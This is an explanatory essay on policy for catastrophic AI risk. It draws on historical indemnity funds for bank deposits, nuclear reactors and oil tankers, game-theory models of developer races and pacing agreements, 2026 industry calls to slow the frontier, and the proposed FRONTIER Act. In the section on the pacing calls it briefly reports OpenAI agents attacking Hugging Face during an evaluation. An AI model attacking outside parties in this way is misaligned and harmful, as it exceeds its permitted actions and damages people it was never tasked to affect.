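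In June 1923 the fund's largest member, the American State Bank of Wichita, failed, and other members absorbed $1.4m of the loss. Banks that left were supposed to stay liable for failures that happened while they were members. But in 1926 the state supreme court ruled that they could end this liability by giving up the bonds they had posted as security, which were worth about 0.5% of their insured deposits. By 1927 fewer than 10% of eligible banks were still members. Depositors in 88 failed banks received nothing from the fund.

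Membership grew until a large bill arrived, and then almost all the banks left. This differs from the unravelling that Akerlof described, in which the safest banks would have left year by year as the fee rose.

Federal officials did not let national banks, which had federal charters, join the state fund. Kansas bankers responded by founding a private insurer. *Kansas’ Experiment with Private Deposit Insurance* (Davison and Ramirez, 2021) reports that about half of the state's national banks were members at the insurer's peak. Banks were more likely to join the private insurer if their neighbours were in the state fund, which suggests that some joined to keep their depositors rather than to get rid of risk.

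The private insurer hired accountants to examine applicants and made each member's shareholders buy stock in the insurer. It charged 0.05% a year on deposits up to the value of a bank's capital and surplus, and 0.1% on the rest. The bank in the example above would have paid $95 a year, and another $5,000 of capital would again have saved it $2.50. Davison and Ramirez found that smaller members let their capital ratios fall by 12–18%, but that membership did not make banks more likely to fail. But the company stopped insuring deposits in 1922, before the worst years for Kansas banks, so nobody knows whether it would have survived them.

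Kansas banks faced a similar choice once federal deposit insurance began in 1934. A significant number of the stronger state banks again stayed out (Spong and Regehr, *Kansas banking in the 1930s*).

### Compulsory funds failed too

*Deposit Insurance in Eight States During the Period 1908-1930* (Warburton, 1959), a study for the federal agency that now insures deposits, covers all eight state funds, every one of which became insolvent.

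| State | Rule on joining | Highest share of eligible banks | Insured deposits never repaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kansas | Voluntary | 66% | 29% |
| Washington | Voluntary | 38% | 15% |
| Texas | Join or post bonds instead | 97% | None |
| Mississippi | Compulsory from 1915 | 100% | None, but a state bond issue paid 29% |
| Oklahoma | Compulsory | 100% | 25% |
| Nebraska | Compulsory | 100% | 38% |
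| South Dakota | Compulsory | 100% | 70% |
| North Dakota | Compulsory | 100% | 75% |

On these figures, depositors did better in the two voluntary states than in most of the compulsory ones. But the comparison doesn't fairly test compulsion, because the farm slump hit some states much harder than others. About 6.3% of North Dakota's state banks failed each year from 1919 to 1928, compared with 7.4% in neighbouring Montana, which had no deposit guarantee fund.

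The compulsory funds mostly failed because their fees were far too low. North Dakota charged its banks about 0.25% of deposits in most years. To cover the losses, it would have needed an average of 1.8%, ten times what it collected. The fund paid depositors less than $2m and left about $18m unpaid.

Compulsion was also incomplete because it applied only to state banks, which could escape by switching to a federal charter. Warburton argues that no state could have kept its fees high enough while banks had this option. If every bank had been forced to join, they could all have passed the cost on to their customers. Nebraska tried to keep collecting fees after its fund collapsed, but the state supreme court called them confiscatory and struck them down.

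Officials also made mistakes unrelated to whether banks had to join. Most states examined banks before admitting them, but the examinations appear to have been perfunctory. Oklahoma kept much of its fund on deposit in a member bank, which then failed. An AI indemnity fund that invested in AI companies' shares would run the same risk.

Texas did best. It kept a reserve and, after each bank failure, charged members a special fee of up to 2% of deposits a year to refill it. By the mid-1920s the special fees were close to the maximum, and banks persuaded legislators to let them leave the scheme if they posted bonds instead. Most left, and the fund became insolvent, but depositors eventually got all their insured money back.

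It is harder to say whether insurance caused the failures. Warburton doubts that it did, because insured banks in six of the eight states failed less often than state banks in several neighbouring states. Wheelock and Wilson cite later work that found more failures in states with deposit insurance, after allowing for other causes. The later work is more persuasive, since neighbouring states could differ in many other ways. Still, the slump was plainly the larger cause.

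Washington's voluntary fund ended the most abruptly. It had no failures for four years. Then, in June 1921, its largest member bank, which held about a fifth of all deposits in the system, failed. The fund charged the other members the maximum special fee, but that was not enough to cover the losses. They could expect another large bill the following year, so all of them left.

### Nuclear operators pay after the accident

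The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 created an indemnity scheme for very rare nuclear accidents. Companies can choose whether to run a nuclear reactor in the United States, but operators of large reactors must join the scheme. In return, the law limits their liability. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* explains that this limit helped encourage private investment in nuclear power.

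The cover has two layers. Operators first buy $500m of private insurance for each reactor site. If an accident does more damage than that, the operators of all large reactors share the excess equally, up to a maximum for each reactor. These payments are called retrospective premiums because operators owe them only after an accident. Congressional Research Service (2025) puts the maximum at about $158m for each of 95 reactors, or $15bn in total. With the private insurance, that makes $15.5bn. The NRC's figure is more than $16bn, probably because the law also allows a 5% surcharge for legal costs.

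Victims might have to wait for some of this money. Under an older limit of about $121m per reactor, the NRC could charge no more than $19m a year, so full payment would have taken more than six years.

Equal shares give an operator little financial reason to be careful. If one reactor causes an accident that uses up the whole second layer, its operator pays $158m, the same as the operator of any other reactor. The operator still has a reason to take care, because a serious accident would probably destroy its own plant. An AI developer has less of its own property at stake, since its model can cause a disaster without damaging the developer's data centres.

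Sharing the bill does give operators a reason to watch one another. Trout argues that the insurers watch them too. A single pool, American Nuclear Insurers, sells all the third-party cover and sends specialist engineers to inspect the plants. It has too few past claims to rely on, so it models how accidents might happen. Trout calls the scheme a successful precedent. It may well have encouraged safety, but no accident has required payment from the second layer, so that part of the scheme remains untested.

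Under the original scheme, the government instead provided an indemnity of up to $500m on top of the $60m of private insurance that operators bought. In exchange, it charged $30 a year for every 1,000 kilowatts of a reactor's heat output, so the operator of a reactor producing a million kilowatts of heat paid $30,000 a year for $500m of cover. That fee would cover the expected cost only if each reactor had an accident of that size less than once in about 17,000 years, and nobody in 1957 could have known whether accidents would be that rare. Because the fee depended on the reactor's size and not its safety, operators did not pay less for being careful.

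Congress later replaced the government's indemnity for large reactors with the retrospective premiums. Reactors below 100,000 kilowatts of electrical output still have government cover.

### Oil tankers: a voluntary scheme that almost everyone joined

In 1967 the tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off the coast of south-west England, and governments had few legal means of making the owner pay for the clean-up. Seven oil companies responded with an agreement called TOVALOP, which took effect in 1969. Tanker owners who signed it promised to pay for cleaning up their spills, up to a limit, and to carry insurance for those costs. In 1971 oil companies added CRISTAL, a fund that paid when the damage exceeded the shipowner's limit. Companies that received oil contributed to the fund in proportion to the amount they received.

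Within a few years, TOVALOP covered more than 90% of the world's tanker tonnage. Owners had a strong commercial reason to join, because the oil companies hired most tankers and could refuse ships whose owners had not joined. In addition, CRISTAL paid only for spills from ships in TOVALOP.

Both schemes were meant to provide compensation until governments could agree on treaties. The first treaties, which came into force in 1975 and 1978, made tanker owners strictly liable, required them to insure, and charged oil importers for a second layer of compensation. The treaties also covered owners who had never joined a voluntary scheme, and gave victims a legal right to be paid. The voluntary schemes continued for countries that had not yet adopted the treaties, until the industry closed them in 1997, soon after stronger versions of the treaties took effect.

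Large business customers and cloud providers could put similar pressure on AI developers by refusing to deal with any that stayed outside a fund. But oil spills were frequent and visible, and insurers could estimate their cost. The oil companies also expected governments to legislate. It is much less clear that customers would insist on cover for a disaster they had never seen and that would mostly harm other people.

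### Terrorism: insurers must offer, customers may refuse

After the attacks of September 2001, many insurers stopped covering terrorism in business policies. The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 required them to offer it again, and the government promised to pay most of their losses from a large attack. The government charges nothing in advance for this coverage, but can recover money afterwards through a surcharge on policies.

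Businesses can turn the cover down, and many do, even though taxpayers help to keep the price low. Brokers' surveys suggest that about a quarter of larger businesses bought it in 2003, and that roughly 60% have bought it in most years since the mid-2000s.

Businesses can choose whether to insure their buildings against terrorism, but almost every state requires employers to buy workers' compensation, which pays employees who are hurt at work. Insurers may not exclude terrorism from that coverage.

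Most victims of an AI disaster would be in the employees' position, with no say in whether the developer bought insurance. Requiring insurers to offer catastrophe cover, with government support, would help developers that want it and cannot find it. An overconfident developer like D would still refuse to buy it.

### How much carries over to AI developers

Most of the state bank funds had hundreds of members, while an AI fund might have five. If the five were of equal size, each would matter as much to the fund as the bank whose failure ended Washington's fund. Suppose that each has posted $500m and that one of them causes a $10bn accident. The accident uses up the fund's $2.5bn, and the other four members owe almost $1.9bn each. If they can leave by giving up what they have posted, as banks could in Kansas, they will probably do so, and the victims will get a quarter of what they are owed.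 The fund could prevent this by making members legally liable for any accident that happens while they belong, even if they later leave, but developers would then be warier of joining.

Developers might also get into trouble together, as the farm banks did. Several models could share a flaw because their developers used similar training methods, or a government could suspend every model like the one that failed. Retrospective premiums would then fall due when developers could least afford them. To match the $15bn second layer for nuclear power, five developers would each pay $3bn, which Anthropic could easily cover from its $131bn. For a $100bn accident, each would owe $20bn. Trout thought start-ups might raise that much if investors were confident, but they may not be straight after an AI disaster.

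The advantage of retrospective premiums for risks that nobody can measure is that no one has to estimate the chance of a disaster in advance, so the fund needs neither expert surveys nor a formula for extinction risk. The drawback is that the safest developer owes as much as the most dangerous one. A government could divide the bill by revenue or training compute, but both reflect size, as the early reactor fee did. A good measure of safety would help only if the fund used it to set fees. Kansas officials could see which banks had too little capital, and those banks failed more often, but the fund kept charging them almost the same as everyone else.

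## When will competing developers keep promises that nobody enforces?

Most banks in Kansas and Washington left their deposit insurance funds once staying became expensive. A developer that promises to slow down for safety faces a similar temptation to break its promise, because its rivals may overtake it during the delay. Game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can show when the developer would keep its promise anyway.

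Suppose two developers each choose every year whether to be cautious or to race. The table shows one developer's expected profit, after allowing for the chance of a disaster that would end its business. Its rival faces the same figures.

| This developer's choice | If its rival is cautious | If its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | $10bn | $1bn |
| Race | $12bn | $6bn |
| Race and pay a $3bn penalty | $9bn | $3bn |
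| Race and pay a $6bn penalty | $6bn | 0 |

Without a penalty, each developer earns more by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and earn $6bn each, although each would earn $10bn if both were cautious. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to be cautious doesn't change these payoffs, so if the developers face this choice only once, both will break their promises.

A $6bn penalty for racing makes caution a developer's better choice whatever its rival does. Both developers then earn $10bn and neither pays the penalty, so a company that cares only about profit might ask for a law that restricts it. If regulators catch only half of those who race, the penalty has to be $12bn to have the same effect. With a $3bn penalty, a developer does best to match what it expects its rival to do, so either mutual caution or a race can last.

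The law must bind both developers. If it binds only one, that developer's profit falls from $6bn to $1bn and its rival keeps racing.

Promises can hold without a law if the two developers compete year after year. Suppose each is cautious until the other races, and then races forever. If breaking the promise gains a developer $2bn in the first year and loses it $4bn in every later year, it will keep the promise as long as a dollar of next year's profit is worth at least 33 cents to it today. This works only if the rival notices the breach and still has time to respond.

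### A race that happens once

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents one of the first formal models of an AI race. Each of n teams has a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Teams choose only once, so none can retaliate. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, e, ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind losing, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

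If the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each chooses a safety level of s = μ/(e·n), capped at 1 (full safety), where n is the number of teams and e is the enmity between them. With μ and e both at 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Halving the enmity lowers the risk to zero with two teams and 60% with five.

More information can make the race more dangerous. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. A team that sees a rival close behind can protect its win by cutting safety a little, while a team without this information has less reason to do so.

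### When restraint can sustain itself

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time. Each firm chooses how fast to develop, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold marks how capable models can become before they are dangerous. It rises at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1, as safety research improves. Once the more capable firm passes the threshold, a disaster may happen at any moment. The hazard, or yearly rate at which disasters arrive, stays the same or rises as that firm gets further past the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

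A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms gain when both advance. Suppose the hazard is a constant λ above the threshold, and that the firms discount future profits at rate r. If they start level with each other and with the threshold, each expects these total profits, as multiples of its current yearly profit:

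- pacing together at speed g, with no risk: 1/(r − g(α−β))
- racing together until disaster: 1/(r + λ − (α−β))

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when λ ≥ (1−g)(α−β). The right-hand side is the profit growth the firms give up by pacing. When the hazard rises with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would give racing the same value.

With g at 0.5 and α−β at 0.2, the condition requires an effective hazard of at least 0.1. The firms would prefer pacing together to racing only if racing carried a risk of roughly 10% a year, or 39% over five years, of ending both businesses. This condition is demanding, and faster profit growth makes it harder to meet. If α−β were 0.6, the hazard would have to be at least 0.3.

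Firms may still race even when both would prefer to pace. Fudenberg and Koh ask when each of two strategies is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by abandoning it alone. Under the first, both firms always race. Under the second, a firm that is behind races, the leader pauses at some point to let it catch up, and both then keep to the threshold. The firms also race under the second strategy if safety research is too far behind. The table uses α = 0.5, β = 0.3 and r = 0.3, with a constant hazard.

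| Yearly hazard | Value of pacing together | Value of racing together | Which strategy is an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.0 | 6.7 | Racing only |
| 15% | 5.0 | 4.0 | Either |
| 30% | 5.0 | 2.5 | Pacing, but not racing |

The lower cutoff comes from the payoff comparison above and is 10% in this example. Below it, either firm would gain by leaving a pacing agreement, however its rival responded. Above the upper cutoff, (1−g)α or 25%, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival keeps racing. Between the two cutoffs, both firms would be better off pacing, but each does better by racing if it expects the other to race, as with the $3bn penalty. A credible promise could be enough in this range, because neither firm gains by racing once it expects the other to pace.

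Below the lower cutoff, a promise will fail and both firms would oppose a legal speed limit. However, the firms' calculations leave out harm to everyone else. At a 5% annual hazard, a disaster that cost outsiders $1 trillion would cause expected harm of about $50bn a year, so legally requiring a slower pace could be worthwhile even though every developer would lose from it. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms counted such losses.

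Governments could also help by speeding up safety research. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs would fall to 4% and 10%, and the firms facing a 5% hazard would prefer to pace.

Whether firms keep a promise to pause depends partly on how late the pause starts. If models are already past the threshold, the firms remain exposed to disaster during the pause while their profits do not grow. At a 15% hazard, two evenly matched firms would pause rather than keep racing only if safety research could catch up within about a year.

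### Models that rivals cannot see

In the analysis so far, each firm sees the other's progress immediately. In practice, a developer can train a better model and keep it private for months. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed delay before a new capability goes into use and becomes visible. A firm that breaks the agreement can race for the whole delay before its rival responds, and it keeps the lead it has built.

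At a 15% hazard, the firms in the example can sustain pacing only if the delay is under about 1.8 years. At 11%, the delay must be under four months. Below 10% they cannot sustain pacing even with no delay, and above 25% they can sustain it with any delay. A six-month delay raises the minimum hazard for pacing only slightly, from 10% to about 11.5%. If α were 1 and β were 0.8, so that a lead mattered more, the same delay would raise it to about 14%.

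A law requiring developers to disclose their internal capabilities could make voluntary pacing possible where secrecy was the obstacle, and regulators would not need to know the right speed. But disclosure can't restrain developers who would all rather race, and those who would rather pace may still race because they distrust each other. A compulsory pace deals with both cases. However, it requires officials to judge how capable a model can safely be, and they may judge badly. It also requires compulsory disclosure, because officials can't enforce a limit on models they don't know about.

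Armstrong and colleagues' finding that information is dangerous seems to contradict Fudenberg and Koh's result. The two differ because Armstrong and colleagues' teams can react to what they learn only by cutting safety, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond when another firm breaks its promise. An outside evaluator might preserve the benefit of information without the danger by reporting only whether each developer has kept to the agreed pace, and not how close the race is.

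Stopping for good is harder to arrange than slowing down. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh, assumes that a firm that stops cannot start again. When the risk is high relative to profits, each firm wants to stop only if its rival does. If the firms can't observe each other well, the result is a war of attrition, in which each keeps going in case the other stops first.

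### Pledges with penalties

Racing is a crude way to punish a rival, since it endangers the punisher too. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a narrower punishment. Two developers compete for a large prize. Unsafe work costs less than safe work and is s times as fast, but with probability p it ends in a disaster that destroys all the developer's gains. If the prize is large enough, both developers do better by working unsafely when p is below 1 − 1/s. They reliably choose safety of their own accord only when p is above 1 − 1/(3s). If s is 1.5, these limits are 33% and 78%. Between the two limits, both would do better by working safely, but competition pushes them to work unsafely.

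In a model of two developers racing, each may first offer to sign a pledge to work safely, which takes effect only if both sign. A signer who breaks the pledge loses speed as punishment, while a developer who refuses to sign is not punished. In simulations where developers copy the most successful strategy, most refuse the pledge when the risk is low. As the risk rises into the middle range, developers who sign, keep their word and punish cheats come to dominate. Refusing is no longer an advantage because these developers also work unsafely when their rival won't sign.

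The result depends on the penalty. Punishment works well when the punisher gives up 0.3 units of speed to take 1 unit from a developer that broke its promise. When both lose 1 unit, some developers make the promise and then break it. An outside institution can impose the penalty instead, though a smaller penalty protects safety less. Developers in this model can decline to make the promise but are penalized for breaking it, so the model describes a contract with damages better than the commitments AI companies usually publish.

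Han and colleagues argue that pledges are better than penalizing all unsafe work, which the same four researchers had studied in *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020). They say such penalties also deter risks worth taking, but by this they mean worth taking for the developers. In their model, a 30% chance of disaster is acceptable when s is 1.5, because nobody outside the race loses anything. If bystanders bear most of the harm, a regulator should worry most about a developer that declines the pledge and takes the risk.

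The simulations also match developers in pairs, so a developer that signs a pledge can be careful with one rival and reckless with another. In a real race, it would face several rivals with the same model and couldn't vary its care in this way. Han and colleagues expect similar results with more players, but leave pledges among many developers to future work.

Developers could keep unenforced promises because bad publicity would lose them users. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) models users who consult the press before adopting an AI product. Its payoffs imply that if every user follows a source that is right with probability q, a developer profits more by being safe when safety costs less than 2q − 1 times what it earns from being adopted. The source must be right more than 70% of the time if safety costs 40%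 of those earnings, and more than 90% of the time if it costs 80%. Cooperation also collapses if good reporting is too expensive. Journalists may meet these conditions for a chatbot that gives bad advice, but they can't review a model that only its developer's staff have seen.

### The 2026 calls for a slower pace

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter on "pacing the frontier". According to Fudenberg and Koh, the signatories urged the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing. They asked the government for a way to make restraint possible, although their own employers set the pace.

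In September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that outside evaluators get employee-like access to every frontier developer, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that governments seek similar arrangements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed itself only to giving evaluators this access. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination are legally challenging and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. He added that companies should set standards together in the meantime because laws take time (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

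OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI wrote, "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan. They gave up very little, since neither had promised to slow down by any stated amount.

By the end of November, Amodei was asking for legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators and limits on speed (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). The main speed limit concerns recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build their successors. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to work on future models, except for safety research, and that Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic also delayed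 the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, which is almost half the lead of a company that is three months ahead.

Anthropic chose this delay without any guarantee that its rivals would do the same, and in the first table that choice earns $1bn. Amodei explains it as part of a "race to the top", in which responsible companies attract recruits and customers, and competitors copy them. To be as profitable as racing, caution would have to bring in an extra $2bn a year if the rival is cautious, or $5bn if the rival races. He says other companies almost always take an interest once a few recruits have told them why they chose Anthropic, but this is an anecdote from someone with a stake in the claim, and it concerns practices that outsiders can see. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence,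 which encourages others to do so. Even without any such reward, the delay would make sense if Anthropic believes the hazard is above Fudenberg and Koh's upper cutoff, where a leader gains by slowing down alone.

The assumption that there are two rivals is only roughly right. In September, Alberto argued in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic and OpenAI dominated the frontier and that others would struggle to catch up. But Freedom Bunker counts four frontier models that Google released between mid-October and 18 November, and Google says one of them leads a coding index. An agreement between two companies would be of little use if a third could overtake them both.

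Developers' conduct is becoming easier to observe now that Anthropic's evaluators have started work. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that such evaluators could shorten or eliminate the delay before rivals learn of a breach, if the findings reach those rivals. Musk thinks research is unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, withholding capabilities makes pacing harder because the race continues unseen. It may also be more dangerous than their model implies. They assume that an AI system causes no harm until its developer deploys it, but the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July were undergoing an evaluation.

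It is doubtful that developers would share the losses. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, every disaster ruins both firms. But the attack on Hugging Face ruined nobody, and an accident that destroyed one developer might send its customers to the others. Suppose racing carries a 15% yearly risk of a catastrophe, but only one catastrophe in three would put the whole industry out of business. The public faces the full 15% risk, while developers weigh a risk closer to 5%, a level at which the firms in the example choose to race.

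Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, distrusts a plan written by the company that is leading the race and preparing to sell its shares. A limit that slowed every developer equally would preserve Anthropic's lead, but in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing strategy the leader waits while its rival catches up. Anthropic's 14-day rule is closer to that strategy because it applies only to models that advance the frontier. A similar law would slow whichever developer was ahead.

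American law may not reach rivals abroad. Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A wait of 60 to 90 days would use up between a sixth and a half of that lead if Chinese developers didn't wait as well, and two waits of 90 days could use up a six-month lead. Amodei would protect the lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips. Alberto quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese newspaper, which called the September plan an attempt to curb China's AI development. Alberto also reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins".

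Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. If both countries feared a disaster enough, restraint could be worthwhile for both, but each would need to know what the other was building. The White House has taken steps towards an incident hotline with China. The two countries could use it to report accidents, but it wouldn't reveal whether either had trained a stronger model without releasing it.

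## How does the threat of a law change what firms volunteer?

Congress has not passed the law that Amodei wants, but the threat of a law can change what developers do. A developer that expects regulation may promise some safety measures, hoping to avoid a stricter rule. Economists began to model this bargain in the 1990s, when governments were signing agreements with polluters instead of regulating them.

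### What a firm will accept

Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, model a regulator who offers a firm a deal. If the firm voluntarily reaches a certain level of protection, the government will drop a proposed law. The firm accepts if the deal costs no more than the law's expected cost:

C(a) ≤ p·C(A)

where a is the voluntary level, A is the legal standard, C is the cost of reaching each, and p is the chance that the law passes.

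Suppose a developer must spend a² million dollars a year to reach safety level a, and a proposed law would require level 10, which costs $100m. If the law has a 25% chance of passing, its expected cost is $25m, so the developer will accept a voluntary level of up to 5 to avoid it. That is half the legal standard, but twice the average level of 2.5 that the public would get by waiting for the legislature.

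| Chance that the law passes | Its expected cost | Most the developer will accept | Expected level from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10m | 3.2 | 1 |
| 25% | $25m | 5 | 2.5 |
| 50% | $50m | 7.1 | 5 |
| 75% | $75m | 8.7 | 7.5 |

The developer accepts more than the expected level because safety gets more expensive as it increases. The first five units cost $25m and the next five cost $75m. If every unit cost the same, the developer would accept at most 2.5. The strictness of the law also matters, so a standard of 20 with only a 6.25% chance of passing would again make the developer accept 5.

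*Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) points out that voluntary agreements can also be cheaper than laws because firms may choose how to meet the goal. If that freedom cut costs by a fifth, the developer facing a 25% chance of a law would accept up to 5.6.

The public gains from such a deal only if partial safety is worth having. If each unit of safety is worth $20m to the public, the five units volunteered are worth $100m, while a 25% chance of a law requiring ten is worth $50m. But some precautions are useless until they are nearly complete. Security that stops ordinary thieves may not stop a foreign intelligence service from stealing a model. If safety is worth $200m at a level of 8 or more and nothing below that, the voluntary deal is worthless, while the chance of a law is still worth $50m, so the public should prefer the chance of a law.

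### Three ways the bargain can weaken

The developer accepts a safety level of 5 only if the regulator can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the developer makes the offer, it will propose the lowest level the regulator would accept. For a regulator that cares only about the average level of safety, that level is just over 2.5, which costs the developer about $6m instead of $25m. A regulator that also counts the developer's costs might settle for about 1.3. Segerson and Miceli conclude that an agreement can leave the environment better or worse off, depending partly on who has the bargaining power. AI developers usually write their own commitments, which suggests that the public gets a level closer to the lower figures.

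When several firms can avert a law together, some may leave the work to others. In *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, Dawson and Segerson (2000) study an industry that can avoid an emissions tax by meeting a joint target. They find that a group of firms will still take part even though others free-ride. Suppose five identical developers must together provide 18 units of safety to avert the law, and each would otherwise face an expected cost of $25m.

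| Developers taking part | Units each | Cost to each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | $13m |
| 4 | 4.5 | $20m |
| 3 | 6 | $36m |

If all five firms take part, one can leave and contribute nothing, because the other four would rather do its share than risk the law. If a second firm left, the remaining three would abandon the agreement, so the agreement ends up with four members and one free-rider.

A voluntary agreement that some firms don't join may be good enough for pollution, since four factories can cut their emissions enough to make up for the fifth. But extra testing by four AI developers does not make the fifth one's model any safer, and the free-rider may be the most reckless. A legislature worried about catastrophe should therefore insist that every developer take part, but then any one of them can block the agreement by refusing.

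A promise may also outlast the threat that produced it. Suppose the developer promises a level of 5, and the chance of a law then falls from 25% to 4%. The developer would now accept a level of only 2, and will cut back to it if nobody can enforce the promise. Legislators who foresee this should not give up a bill in return for a promise. They can trust the promise more if they could quickly revive the bill, or if the developer has already spent the money. For example, a developer can dismiss outside evaluators within days, but it gains little by removing security it has already built.

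Developers can also lobby to make the law less likely. If $5m of lobbying cuts the law's chance of passing from 25% to 15%, the developer saves $10m in expected costs and will then volunteer no more than 3.9.

Governments sometimes use voluntary programmes when there is no real threat. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, argues that programmes offering technical help and good publicity may be weak tools that governments use when political opposition rules out a tax. Some programmes offer more valuable rewards. Performance Track, an American environmental programme, gave its members less frequent reporting, more flexible air permits and faster reviews (Innes and Sam, 2008). But without a threat, a firm will do only as much as the rewards are worth to it.

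### Giving the public less reason to campaign

Firms may also volunteer safety measures without striking a deal with anyone. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models consumers who must bear the cost of organising before politicians will act. Firms can discourage them from organising by volunteering enough that a campaign is no longer worth its cost.

Suppose citizens value each unit of safety at $10m and could win a legal standard of 10 units by spending $40m on a campaign. If developers volunteer nothing, citizens gain $60m by campaigning. If developers volunteer 6 units, the law would add only $40m of benefits, which is no more than the campaign would cost, so citizens have no reason to campaign. They still get $60m worth of safety, and developers spend $36m instead of $100m. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* gives conditions under which self-regulation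 like this makes nobody worse off, once the costs of influencing policy are counted. Developers can volunteer less where organising is harder. If the campaign cost $80m, they would need to volunteer only 2 units.

Maxwell and colleagues found that American firms cut their releases of toxic chemicals when conservation groups gained members. The study used membership as a measure of the threat of regulation, but that threat might not explain the whole effect, because rising membership may also mean that customers and employees care more about pollution.

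Campaigning against AI seems to be getting easier. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), 64% of Americans polled in September thought AI was developing too fast. A group called Irreplaceable has begun a campaign costing at least $1m to halt all frontier development. If the theory that easier campaigning leads firms to do more voluntarily holds for AI, developers should be volunteering more safety measures even before Congress votes on anything.

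### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed bipartisan bill is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. It grew out of a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the House Democrats' commission on AI opposed that draft within hours of its release.

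The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office sets out three tiers of duties. Each tier includes the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Any developer training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious safety incidents |
| Large | Those with revenue above $50m and at least $1bn of AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; have a yearly audit; report catastrophic risks |
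| Very large | Those with revenue above $5bn and at least $10bn of such spending | Hire an independent verification organisation |

An independent verification organisation is a government-licensed private body that checks a developer's safety practices. It would assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test is weaker than the one in Shavell's model of care, where a firm should take any precaution that prevents more harm than it costs. A model worth $50bn with an expected catastrophic harm of $2bn would pass, even if the developer could halve that harm by spending $0.5bn.

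Fines under these tiers could reach $1m a day for each violation. A single violation lasting all year would cost at most $365m, so a developer could save money by paying the fine instead of spending $0.5bn on the missing precaution.

The bill's emergency orders are a stronger deterrent. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1bn of property damage. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, which the Secretary could renew after a new finding. Defying an order would cost up to $10m a day for each violation, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

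### The Senate talks and rival plans

Hopes for a Senate bill rose and fell within three weeks. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce one the following week. The negotiators were the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that they were considering a duty of care requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophes. Under the proposal, the government could also block the release of unsafe models, and developers could challenge its decisions in court. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) adds that the commerce secretary might be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps.

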